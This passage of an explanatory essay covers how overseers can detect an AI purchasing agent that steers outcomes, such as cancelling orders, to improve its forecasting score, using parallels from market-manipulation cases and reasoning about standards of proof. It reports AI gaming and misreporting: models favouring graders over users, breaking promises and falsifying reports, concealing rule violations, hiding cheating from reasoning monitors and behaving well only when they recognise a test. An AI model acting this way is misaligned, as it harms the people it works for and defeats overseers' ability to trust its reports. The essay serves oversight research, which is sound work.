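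If the influence is subtle, a trial may need more cases than anyone could ethically or affordably supply. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that deploying a predictive model may then be inappropriate, unless a non-experimental method can detect its influence.

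## How can overseers tell that the influence was aimed at the score?

A trial may show that deliveries match the purchasing agent's forecasts more closely when the agent keeps control of the orders, without showing whether the agent was trying to raise its score. Market investigators have the same difficulty with trades that move a price, and they usually prove purpose from circumstantial evidence. They look for trades that lose money on their own but benefit another position the trader holds, trading concentrated around the time a price is set, messages that reveal intent, and lies told afterwards.

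*Derivatives' Roles in Manipulation* (Ledgerwood and Verlinda, 2017) divides a manipulation into a trigger, the act that biases a market outcome; a nexus, the biased outcome; and a target, the position that gains from it. For the purchasing agent, these might be a cancelled order, a missed delivery and the score on a locked-in forecast. An overseer can usually see all three in the records, but it is hard to show that the agent cancelled the order to improve its score.

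### Actions that make no sense for the job

Anthony DiPlacido, the trader who passed over better prices to influence a settlement price, was trading electricity futures for a customer, Avista Energy. The trades made little sense by themselves, but Avista also had private contracts whose value depended on the settlement price. An appeals court upheld the finding that DiPlacido had manipulated prices, and the CFTC's *Release Number 5740-09* (2009) gives his final penalty as $680,000 and a 20-year trading ban. In a later case, the CFTC alleged that the food company Kraft had bought wheat futures in quantities it could not use, and that this lowered the price of the physical wheat it was buying in Toledo.

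Ledgerwood and Verlinda suggest comparing the cost of such trades with the gain on the other position. The scheme makes money if

x < y × z,

where x is the cost of the trades, y is the price movement they cause and z is the size of the position that benefits. If the gain is no larger than the cost, the position looks like an ordinary hedge. They warn that this is not a sharp dividing line, because a hedge can look too large merely because the trade it protected turned out smaller than planned.

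After a forecast of 20%, a missed delivery improves the purchasing agent's Brier score by 0.6 points compared with a delivery. If the forecast was honest, cancelling lowers the chance of delivery from 0.2 to zero, so the average gain is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 points. The overseer should compare this gain with the company's loss from the cancellation, not the agent's. An agent that earns nothing for deliveries loses nothing by cancelling, so counting only its own loss would make every cancellation after a low forecast look suspicious.

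One test is a blind review, in which an experienced buyer reads the order files without seeing the forecasts or scores and judges whether each action made sense given what the agent knew at the time. Suppose the agent handled 400 orders, half of them with forecasts below 50%, and the buyer finds 24 cancellations that had no good purchasing reason. If these were random mistakes, about 12 of them should involve orders with low forecasts, where a cancellation helps the score. Random mistakes would produce 20 or more such cancellations only about once in 1,300 times. However, difficult orders may attract both low forecasts and more mistakes, so the review alone can't show that the agent was aiming at the score.

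### Timing and cover stories

In March 2007, traders at the Chicago office of Optiver, a Dutch firm, agreed to buy or sell oil contracts at whatever price the exchange set at the close. They then traded heavily in the opposite direction just before and during the close. If they had agreed to buy, for example, their selling pushed the closing price down, so they paid less. Finextra's *HFT firm Optiver pays 14m over oil price manipulation* reports at least 19 attempts, of which at least five succeeded.

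The CFTC cited emails and phone recordings in which Optiver's staff discussed their efforts to "hammer", "whack" and "bully" prices. The CFTC's *Release Number 6239-12* (2012) also refers to false and misleading statements that hid the scheme from exchange officials. The firm made over $1 million and paid $14 million under a 2012 court order.

Timing alone is weak evidence. DRW made most of its bids in the minutes that mattered most for the settlement price, and it still won in court. Timing is stronger evidence when a trader reverses its behavior as soon as the price is set. The CFTC accused Parnon Energy of holding a large amount of crude oil until one settlement price was set, then dumping it when its other contracts would gain from a fall in the price.

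An overseer could look for similar reversals by the purchasing agent, such as cancelling valves on Thursday and ordering the same valves again on Monday, after the forecast has been scored. The overseer could also move the scoring deadline for some randomly chosen orders, so that the company scores whether the valves arrive by Wednesday, though it still needs them by Friday. If the agent forecasts a late delivery and asks the supplier to hold the shipment until Thursday, but only for orders with the Wednesday deadline, it is probably protecting its forecast.

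In the purchasing case, the agent's own account of its work corresponds to Optiver's statements to the exchange. The company can ask the agent for a weekly report on cancellations and compare it with the order log. AI systems sometimes hide what they have done. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes Google's Gemini 3 breaking an explicit rule after a tool returned an unexpected response. In its written reasoning, the model identified the rule and a permitted alternative, and also discussed how to conceal the violation from the user.

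Still, an agent that omits a cancellation from its report may just be careless, and one that treats protecting its forecast as part of the job may report the cancellation openly. A false reason for the cancellation is stronger evidence than an omission. If the agent reports that the customer withdrew but the company has no message from the customer, the agent has either made up the withdrawal or made a serious mistake.

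### Changing the forecast and removing the score

Unlike market investigators, an overseer of AI agents can put the same decision-maker in the same situation again with a different stake in the outcome.

Suppose the agent has submitted its forecast in a simulated warehouse. The overseer then copies the simulation many times from that moment. The scoring system uses a forecast of 20% in a randomly chosen half of the copies and 80% in the rest. The order, the supplier and the company's instructions are the same in every copy. With 20%, the agent scores better if the valves don't arrive, and with 80% it scores better if they do. An agent that is steering will tend to neglect or cancel the order in the first group and chase the supplier in the second, while a diligent agent will do the same work in both.

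The agent must not take the new number as information about the supplier. An agent that finds a 20% forecast in its records may conclude that the order is in trouble and respond as a good buyer would, by chasing the supplier harder or by cancelling and buying the valves elsewhere. The overseer should therefore tell the agent that the number was drawn at random and affects only its score.

Another test is to remove the score after the agent has submitted its forecast. The company tells the agent that the question no longer counts, perhaps because the warehouse won't publish a usable record, so the agent gains nothing by making the forecast come true. If the agent cancels 15% of doubtful orders when the forecast counts and 2% when it doesn't, the company needs about 70 orders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

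An agent can fail the changed-forecast test and pass the removed-score test. It may have learned during training to cancel whenever its forecast is low, and keep doing so out of habit. Or it may have learned to make its forecasts come true whether or not anyone scores them. Either way, its cancellations would depend on the forecast but continue after the score was removed. The company should not clear an agent just because removing the score made no difference.

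The table lists the results an overseer should expect from an agent that steers outcomes to raise its score, one that works diligently, and one whose mistakes happen to raise its score.

| Test | Steering for the score | Diligent work | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the scored forecast | Actions push the delivery towards the new forecast | Actions stay the same | Actions stay the same |
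| Remove the score | Suspicious actions become rarer | Work continues as before | Mistakes continue |
| Review actions without seeing the forecasts | Unexplained actions mostly help the score | Actions have good business reasons | Unexplained actions help and hurt the score about equally |
| Move the scoring deadline | Actions move with it | Actions follow the date when the company needs the goods | No consistent pattern |
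| Compare reports with the log | Omissions or false reasons may cover actions that helped the score | Reports match the log | Errors have no connection with the score |

The blind review, the moved deadline and the search for reversals are inferred from how investigators build trading cases. The other tests have closer precedents in AI research. In experiments with GPT-4, Ward and colleagues guaranteed an outcome and watched whether the behaviour stopped, which is the same logic as the removed-score test. An experiment on models' beliefs about their graders, described below, resembles the changed-forecast test.

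Automated market surveillance checks for suspicious patterns of orders, which is a narrower task than establishing what a trader was aiming at. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested compliance controls on AI trading agents in a simulated market. In 1,680 sessions with two Claude models doing legitimate tasks, the only alerts came from models trading with their own earlier orders, which can happen through an oversight. A separate detector caught all 2,400 sessions of 24 spoofing-like strategies that an automated search had found, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large legitimate trader. The detector had been trained on the same family of strategies, so its perfect detection rate is little evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones. Nandi and colleagues state that their patterns do not estimate intent.

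### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether language models do what they believe earns reward, even when users or developers want something else. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that tries to please it will behave the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

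The researchers trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, all written as if the grader's preferences were real. They did this rather than describe the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the description or recognise a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

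The method failed in early attempts, in which the documents described only one party's preferences. For example, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. The same problem would arise if the purchasing agent treated its assigned forecast as evidence about the supplier.

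The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers written in style A, the measure is

R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For most of the coding results, Højmark and colleagues compared log odds instead of shares, because a share already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

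To check the method, researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in almost every comparison. The exceptions came from the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way.

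They then examined four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. At each stage, they made 36 retrained copies of the model and gave them 14 kinds of coding task. As training progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Its choices in conflicts among those three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

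In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned these preferences the other way around. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
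|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. An overseer who tested only the late model that believed honesty was rewarded would have found it fairly trustworthy.

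Both sets of documents also made the early model break far fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much discussion of honesty made the model more honest in general. This is one reason to compare two altered copies with each other rather than with the original.

Training that rewards cheating made models more sensitive to the grader's wishes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to cheat in that way.

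The results come mostly from short coding tasks, and the o3 results come from a single training run. The researchers had to revise the documents and training method extensively, so finding no effect in a new model could mean that the model does not seek reward or that the method failed. Newer models may also behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

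The experiment also did not involve forecasting. The grader rewarded a coding style or a finished task, which the model could provide without changing events in the outside world. To adapt the method, a company could train two copies of its purchasing agent on different sets of invented documents. In both sets, managers want the valves, but the grader rewards only accurate forecasts in one set and only deliveries in the other. If the copy that believes forecasts are rewarded cancels more of the orders it has called doubtful than the other copy does, it is giving up valves to raise its score.

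### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models reason in writing before they act, and that reasoning can be as revealing as the Optiver emails. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) used one model to read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, on coding tasks. The monitor could detect cheating far more effectively this way than by watching actions and outputs alone, even when it was the weaker model.

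A model can act for a reason it never writes down. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without discussing the grader.

Mentioning the score does not prove steering either. The purchasing agent might write that a cancellation will help its forecast, even though it is cancelling because the customer has withdrawn. The overseer can test a stated reason by rerunning the case with that circumstance changed. For example, if the agent writes that it cancelled because the supplier was unreliable, the overseer can make the supplier reliable. If the agent still cancels, that was probably not the real reason, or at least not the only one.

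Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total amount of cheating rose by the same 26%, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

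A monitor that counted suspicious phrases would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. A company that punished its purchasing agent for writing about its forecasting score might likewise train it to stop mentioning the score without changing what it does.

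Overseers may also have less reasoning to read. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) discusses a news report that OpenAI was exploring a technique that would make its models reveal less of their thinking. Losing that reasoning matters most when the actions look innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

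A developer with access to a model's internal calculations can also look for evidence there. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of awareness of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, and the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence that the representation affects behaviour than finding the representation alone. A developer could similarly suppress the purchasing agent's representation of the forecasting score and check whether the cancellations stop, but a company that rents its agent from a developer usually can't do this itself.

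### When the agent recognises a test

An agent that cares about its score has a reason to behave well when it thinks someone is testing it. Højmark and colleagues found examples of this. One model sided with the users, writing that it should follow their preference because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated a conflict between the grader and users as a test, and wrote the code that users preferred.

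If the purchasing agent is randomly assigned a forecast or suddenly told that its score no longer counts, it might likewise leave doubtful orders alone during the test and go back to cancelling them afterwards. The falling rate of cheating in the newest models is open to the same doubt, since a model that recognises tests more often may also cheat less in them.

The company could get around this by running the removed-score test on real orders as part of the agent's normal work. Every Monday, once the forecasts are in, it could pick half of them at random, tell the agent which ones will count, and ignore the rest when calculating its score. If the agent cancelled more of the doubtful orders whose forecasts counted than of those whose forecasts didn't, the company could attribute the difference to the score.

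An agent that worked out the purpose of the draw could defeat it by cancelling equally often in both groups, or by not cancelling any wanted orders. In the second case, the company would get its valves while the draws continued, but would not know what the agent would do once they stopped.

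## How much evidence is enough to act on?

Suppose the purchasing agent cancels doubtful orders more often when its forecasts appear to count. That is evidence of steering, but chance or a flaw in the test could also explain it. The company could have a manager approve each cancellation, stop using the agent, or publicly accuse the developer of selling an agent that sabotages orders. If the agent is not steering, the approvals waste a little of the manager's time, while the accusation could ruin the developer. The accusation therefore requires stronger evidence, just as courts demand more certainty before imposing harsher consequences.

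### Standards of proof

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) describes three standards of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The third standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, falls between these two. The court conceded that no study had directly tested how jurors understand the differences.

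Each standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake differently. Under the ordinary civil standard, the two sides share it about equally. The criminal standard puts almost all of it on society, which accepts that some guilty people will go free.

In civil manipulation cases, the accuser must meet the ordinary standard of proof by showing that the claim is more likely than not to be true. The CFTC confirmed this for its fraud-based rule in 2011, after Senator Carl Levin proposed making traders prove that their conduct was not manipulative. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), courts depart from the ordinary standard only when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases such as when the government tries to revoke someone's citizenship.

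Prosecutors have to meet the criminal standard even when a regulator is suing over the same trades. Neil Phillips, a hedge fund manager, expected the South African rand to strengthen against the dollar after an election. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2025), he bought an option for his fund that would pay $20 million if the exchange rate reached a set level before the option expired. In December 2017 he traded to push the rate to that level. The CFTC filed a civil suit in 2022. In the criminal case, a court convicted him of commodities fraud, and the Supreme Court declined to take up his appeal in June 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*). Much like an agent that steers after submitting a forecast, Phillips made a prediction, took a stake in it, and then made it come true.

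The CFTC needs less evidence to protect a market than to punish a trader. The statute quoted in *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* lets the agency order an exchange to act whenever it has "reason to believe" that there is an emergency, which includes threatened manipulation. Reed Smith's *A Review of the CFTC's Emergency Powers* lists measures that include letting traders only close their existing positions and, in extreme cases, suspending trading in a contract. Restricting a named person is harder. In *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, a U.S. District Court judge heard eight days of evidence and then refused to bar a trader from certain markets while the case against him continued.

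### One win in 35 years

In *De Principatibus*, a speech he gave as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2009) reported that the agency had filed 35 cases of manipulation or attempted manipulation since 2001 and imposed nearly $460 million in penalties. Yet in its 35-year history it had won only one futures manipulation case that a defendant fought to the end, and the rest of its successes were settlements.

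The one win was against the electricity trader Anthony DiPlacido. The CFTC had extensive evidence, which the Second Circuit reviewed in *DiPlacido v. CFTC* (2009). On the days in question, his trades in the last two minutes of trading averaged 14% of the day's volume. Several witnesses confirmed that he had ignored better bids and offers, and an expert testified that his trading had probably caused artificial prices. The CFTC also had recordings of his phone calls. He had told a contact to use the code words "don't be shy" instead of openly asking him to trade at the worst price.

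Few cases come with recordings like these. Chilton described a lawsuit that accused Energy Transfer Partners of pushing down natural gas prices in Houston and thereby lowering futures prices. A court dismissed the suit twice. The plaintiffs had argued that the fall in futures prices was a direct and foreseeable result, but they also had to allege that the company specifically intended it. The company had paid $10 million to settle a CFTC case based on many of the same facts.

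Artificial prices were also hard to prove. In *CFTC flexes muscles in Kraft, DRW cases*, Daniel Nathan, a former deputy director of enforcement at the CFTC, recalls that each side would bring its own economists. It was then easiest for a judge or jury to conclude that nobody had shown the price was artificial.

The CFTC struggled because it had to prove several facts at once. The required level of certainty was already the lowest of the three, but an overseer who is 80% sure of each of four unrelated facts is only 41% sure that all four are true. Congress responded by reducing what the agency had to prove. The resulting fraud-based rule no longer required proof of an artificial price and accepted recklessness in place of specific intent, but it kept the ordinary civil standard. Aitan Goelman, who once ran the CFTC's enforcement division, writes in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For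 The CFTC To Prove* that the agency's poor record was one of the reasons for the rule.

Some lawyers think the complaints about the old test were exaggerated. vLex's *Has The Law Of Manipulation Lost Its Moorings?* points out that most crimes require proof of intent, and that prosecutors regularly prove it with circumstantial evidence. A single win is also weak evidence of how often the CFTC would have won, because it took so few cases to trial.

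Enforcement did increase later. In Markets Media's *CFTC Ramps Up Anti-Spoofing* (2018), the agency's enforcement director says it brought roughly six manipulation cases a year from 2009 to 2017 and 26 the following year. The new rule can't fully explain the increase, because it had been in force since 2011. The agency was also pursuing spoofing, a separate offence that, Goelman notes, doesn't require proof that the trader's goal was manipulation.

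A company can shorten its own list in the same way. To take away the agent's power to cancel orders, the company needs to know only that the agent cancels orders the company wants. The company needs evidence of the agent's motive if it plans to accuse the agent of steering or to choose a remedy that depends on the cause.

### What a failed test is worth

Suppose 1 forecasting agent in 100 steers. A test catches 80% of the agents that steer and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If an agent fails the test, the chance that it steers is only 14%.

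For example, if we test 10,000 agents and 100 of them steer, the test flags 80 of those 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest agents, or 495. Only 80 of the 575 flagged agents are therefore steering.

A steering agent is 16 times as likely to fail as an honest one (80% against 5%), so one failure multiplies the odds that an agent is steering by 16. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 16 to 99 after one failure. If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, failing both raises the odds to 256 to 99, or a 72% chance. Failing three independent tests raises the chance to 98%.

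The chance that a failing agent steers depends heavily on the share of agents that steer, which nobody has measured. If 1 agent in 1,000 steers, the chance that an agent steers is 1.6% after one failure and 20% after two. If 1 in 10 steers, the chance is 64% after a single failure. The company should assume a higher starting figure for an agent whose training rewarded influence, such as one trained in a simulated warehouse, than for one trained only on questions that had already resolved.

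The test's error rates are uncertain too. A developer can estimate what fraction of steering agents the test catches by deliberately training some agents to steer, but those may be easier to catch than agents that learned to steer on their own.

### Why three tests may be worth little more than one

Errors in different tests on the same model are rarely independent. Suppose some honest agents treat any message about their score as a hint that the order is in trouble, and change their behaviour. They would fail both the test that changes the scored forecast and the test that removes the score. Running either test a thousand more times would measure this reaction more precisely but wouldn't show that it was innocent.

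The table shows what happens if half the false alarms come from agents with a quirk that makes them fail every test, and the other half occur independently. Each test still wrongly flags 5% of honest agents.

| Result, out of 10,000 agents | Steering agents | Honest agents if errors are independent | Chance of steering | Honest agents if half the errors are shared | Chance of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
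| Fails one test | 80 | 495 | 14% | 495 | 14% |
| Fails two out of two | 64 | 25 | 72% | 254 | 20% |
| Fails three out of three | 51 | 1 | 98% | 248 | 17% |

When the tests share errors, failing a third test slightly lowers the probability that an agent is steering. This is because a fifth of the steering agents that failed the first two tests pass the third, while almost none of the honest agents with the quirk do. A company that assumed the errors were independent would be 98% sure that the agent was steering, when it probably was not.

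Combining different kinds of evidence helps more than repeating similar tests. If an agent misunderstands messages about its score, tests that rely on those messages can mislead, but a blind review of its old orders doesn't use them. Different tests can still share errors that come from the orders themselves. An agent that handles the least reliable suppliers may look suspicious in several tests because its work involves more cancellations.

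Copies of one model don't count as separate cases. If 500 companies use the same purchasing agent and it fails the same test at each one, the failures may all have one cause. Acting on a mistaken finding would make all 500 companies lose a useful agent.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The evidence a company needs depends on what it plans to do. Let L be the loss from a response if the agent is honest, and G the gain if the agent is steering, both compared with doing nothing. The response is worthwhile on average when the chance of steering is above

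L ÷ (L + G).

When the two amounts are equal, the threshold is 50%, which matches the ordinary civil standard. The table uses invented figures for three responses.

| Response | Loss if the agent is honest | Gain if it is steering | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager approves cancellations, and the company seals some forecasts | $500 | $9,500 | 5% |
| The company withdraws the agent for retraining | $20,000 | $30,000 | 40% |
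| The company publishes a finding that the agent steers | $950,000 | $50,000 | 95% |

In the original example, one failed test justifies the approvals, two independent failures justify withdrawing the agent, and three justify the public finding. If the tests share half their errors, even three failures justify only the approvals.

The thresholds change when the company compares the responses with each other. Approvals already prevent some of the harm, so withdrawing the agent prevents less additional harm. With these figures, withdrawal is better than approvals only if the chance of steering is above about 49%. The last row also includes harm to the developer, which a company considering only its own interests might ignore. If a missed case could stop a factory or start a bank run, G would be far larger and the company should act on much weaker evidence.

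Financial regulators already work roughly this way. Chilton reported that the CFTC referred more than 170 cases to criminal authorities from 2002 to 2008. Prosecutors took up 65, and the CFTC pursued all the others itself, with a favourable outcome in each. Prosecutors may have declined some cases because they had limited time, but the CFTC could still obtain civil remedies without criminal charges.

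### Where overseers differ from courts

A criminal court protects the defendant from undeserved punishment, and it usually judges an act that happened once. It can't rerun a trader's decision to see what he would have done with a different bet. Before the trial in *CFTC v. Wilson*, the judge ruled that the evidence could reasonably support either side, according to Covington's *Pre-trial Briefing* (2016). When evidence is that evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. A company with equally balanced evidence about an agent can rerun the agent or ask the developer to examine its internal calculations. It can also restrict the agent cheaply until the results arrive.

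*Addington* is a closer parallel than a criminal trial. The case was about committing a man to a mental hospital, which is not a punishment and depends on what he is likely to do. The Supreme Court did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because doctors and family could notice a mistake and have it corrected. It also doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove a diagnosis to that standard. An overseer would have much the same difficulty proving what a language model's aims are.

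The court still required more than the ordinary civil standard, because the man could lose his liberty, and it warned against committing anyone over a few isolated instances of unusual conduct. Withdrawing a purchasing agent doesn't take away anyone's liberty, and the company can restore the agent the next day. A public accusation is harder to undo, so it needs stronger evidence.

A company can also make the developer prove that the agent is safe. Similarly, under US employment law, an employer who claims that a worker is exempt from overtime pay has to prove it. The workers in *E.M.D. Sales* argued that employers should face a higher standard of proof because they control much of the evidence. The court kept the ordinary standard but left the burden on the employer.

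A developer controls the training records and the model, so it can investigate more easily than its customer. It can't prove that an agent will never steer, but the contract could require a specific result, such as no unjustified cancellations in 300 randomly chosen orders. An agent that wrongly cancelled 1% of its orders would have only a 5% chance of passing. The customer should choose the tests and see every result. If a developer ran five independent tests that each catch 80% of steering agents, and reported only the best result, a steering agent would have a 67% chance of appearing clean.

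### The cost of acting too soon

A low threshold can lead companies to withdraw useful agents. If they withdrew every agent that failed one test, they would lose about six honest agents for each one that was steering. Repeated testing makes this worse, because an honest agent tested every month has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year if the errors are independent. Companies should therefore judge an agent on its whole record, including the tests it passed.

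Developers would also adapt to a strict policy by selling agents that never cancel anything, since those would be the safest to sell, and customers would pay for valves they no longer need. Even requiring approval has a drawback, because a manager who has to check dozens of routine cancellations may start approving them without reading the files.

Retraining carries a different risk, because an agent may learn to pass the test while still steering. Something similar happened in the small training run from Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, where a penalty that also applied to the model's reasoning made it mention its cheating less often without making it cheat less. Suppose that, of the 80 steering agents the test caught, retraining cures 40 and teaches the other 40 to evade it. The number of steering agents falls from 100 to 60, but all 60 now pass the test, along with the 9,900 honest agents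 and the 40 cured ones. The share of passing agents that steer therefore rises from 1 in 470 to 1 in 167.

The company can reduce this risk by keeping at least one test out of training and not telling the developer how that test works. If the retrained agent passes the familiar tests but fails that one, the company should keep requiring the manager's approval and try a different remedy. More training against the familiar tests would probably make the agent better at passing them, so the company would learn less from each pass.

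## Can scoring and training remove the reason to steer?

A company that withdraws a steering agent still needs forecasts, and the replacement will have the same incentives unless the company changes how it scores or trains agents. Most of the changes researchers have proposed address the influence an agent has through its published forecast. Fewer also protect against an agent that can act on the outcome directly, for example by canceling an order.

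### Flat pay with audits

Audit penalties bring the best report under a proper scoring rule closer to the honest one but never make the two equal. In the earlier example of Chan's drift model, with a 70% baseline, an expected penalty of five times the squared misreport lowers the best report from 76.7% to 70.7%.

Chan removes the remaining distortion by paying the forecaster a fixed amount, whatever it forecasts and whatever happens. Its expected reward is then

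k − c × D(report, baseline),

where k is the fixed pay, c is the cost of failing an audit, and D is the chance of failing one. D is zero for an honest report and grows as the report moves away from the baseline, so honesty is the best policy. The arrangement resembles a salary that an official loses for falsifying figures.

But an auditor must recognize a misreport, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one. Chan also leaves open how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. An auditor of the purchasing agent could compare its forecast with the supplier's messages that the agent had read. The auditor should not judge the forecast by whether the valves arrived, because that would give the agent a stake in the delivery again.

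A flat reward also leads the forecaster to report the baseline probability, which can become wrong once people read it. In Chan's election model, supporters of a likely winner stay at home, so a candidate with a 90% baseline chance wins only 64% of the time once the forecaster honestly publishes that figure.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which Chan names as the closest earlier work, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed counterfactual scoring, in which an AI's answer is scored only when nobody has read it. The purchasing company could draw lots after each forecast. One time in twenty, it would seal the forecast until the order's outcome was known and then score it. Otherwise, the manager would read the forecast and the agent would get a fixed reward, whatever happened to the valves.

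The company scores only the sealed forecasts, which nobody reads, and the agent doesn't know which forecasts will be sealed. Its best report is therefore the probability of delivery if nobody reads the forecast. The sealing trial described earlier doesn't have this effect, because there the company scores the released forecasts too.

Counterfactual scoring doesn't penalize a forecaster for a warning that prevents the outcome it predicts. In the simplified epidemic described earlier, a forecaster scored only on unread forecasts would predict high infections, because policymakers who don't read the forecast do nothing. If they do read it, they impose social distancing and the prediction turns out wrong, but that forecast isn't scored.

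The drawback is that the company does without one forecast in twenty, perhaps including the one about its most important order. It could seal one in a hundred instead, but then 1,000 orders would yield only about ten scored forecasts. The released forecasts also estimate the chance that an order arrives if the supplier sees no forecast, which may not be what the manager asked for. Suppose that chance is 70% for the valves. The agent reports 70%, the supplier reads this and gives the order priority, and the chance rises to 78%, which nobody has forecast.

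An overseer would have to check that released forecasts don't affect the sealed orders. If a supplier reads nineteen optimistic forecasts and starts treating the customer better in general, the sealed twentieth order is also more likely to arrive. The agent would then benefit from exaggerating all twenty.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

The company could ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond, instead of sealing forecasts. In the epidemic, the forecaster would say that infections will be low with distancing and high without it. Both statements are correct whatever the policymakers decide, whereas any single forecast of the infection level would be wrong under at least one decision.

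This works only if the listed responses cover every way the forecast can affect the event. Boeken and colleagues prove that if an overseer knows only which things can affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds. The purchasing agent might forecast a 50% chance of delivery if the manager does nothing and 80% if the manager phones the supplier. If the supplier can also read these forecasts, they may affect delivery in a way that doesn't depend on the manager's decision.

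Conditional forecasts still need a suitable score. Under the Brier score, as described earlier, an agent can gain by understating one supplier's chances so that the manager picks another whose deliveries are easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues show that an agent can gain from a false forecast even for the option the manager chooses. Suppose supplier A has a 50% chance of delivering and supplier B has a 10% chance, and the manager chooses B only after hearing a forecast of 20% for it. If the agent is honest, the manager chooses A and the agent's Brier score averages 0.25, where lower is better. If the agent reports 20% for B, the manager chooses B and the score averages 0.10. Few real managers would decide this way, but the result means that no ordinary proper score works for every way of making decisions.

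**Paying for good decisions.** Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One pays the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small addition for accuracy:

value of the result + Δ × accuracy score.

Both parts run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better, and Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two options. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 point, and supplier A has a 50% chance of delivering while supplier B has 25%. The gap is 0.25, so the company could set Δ at 0.2. If accuracy is measured as 1 minus the Brier score, an honest agent that leads the manager to A expects 0.65 points, while an agent that misleads the manager into choosing B expects about 0.41.

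The company has to express what it wants as a number, which is easy for a single delivery but hard for a merger or a public health policy. It also has to know the size of the gap in advance. The score strictly rewards accuracy only for the option the manager chooses, so the forecasts for rejected suppliers may be poor.

**Removing the reward for predictability.** The other remedy drops the uncertainty term from the average Brier score and charges the forecaster only for inaccuracy. Nobody can observe this from a single order, but the company can estimate it from a batch of n similar orders with the same forecast f. If a share s of them arrives, the estimate is

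(s − f)² − s(1 − s) ÷ (n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for luck. If the agent forecasts 70% for ten orders and eight arrive, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.018, or about −0.008. A single estimate can be negative, but over many batches the estimates average to the true squared error. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is zero whether the event is certain or a coin toss, so it has no reason to prefer predictable events. In the bank-run example, the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all score equally well.

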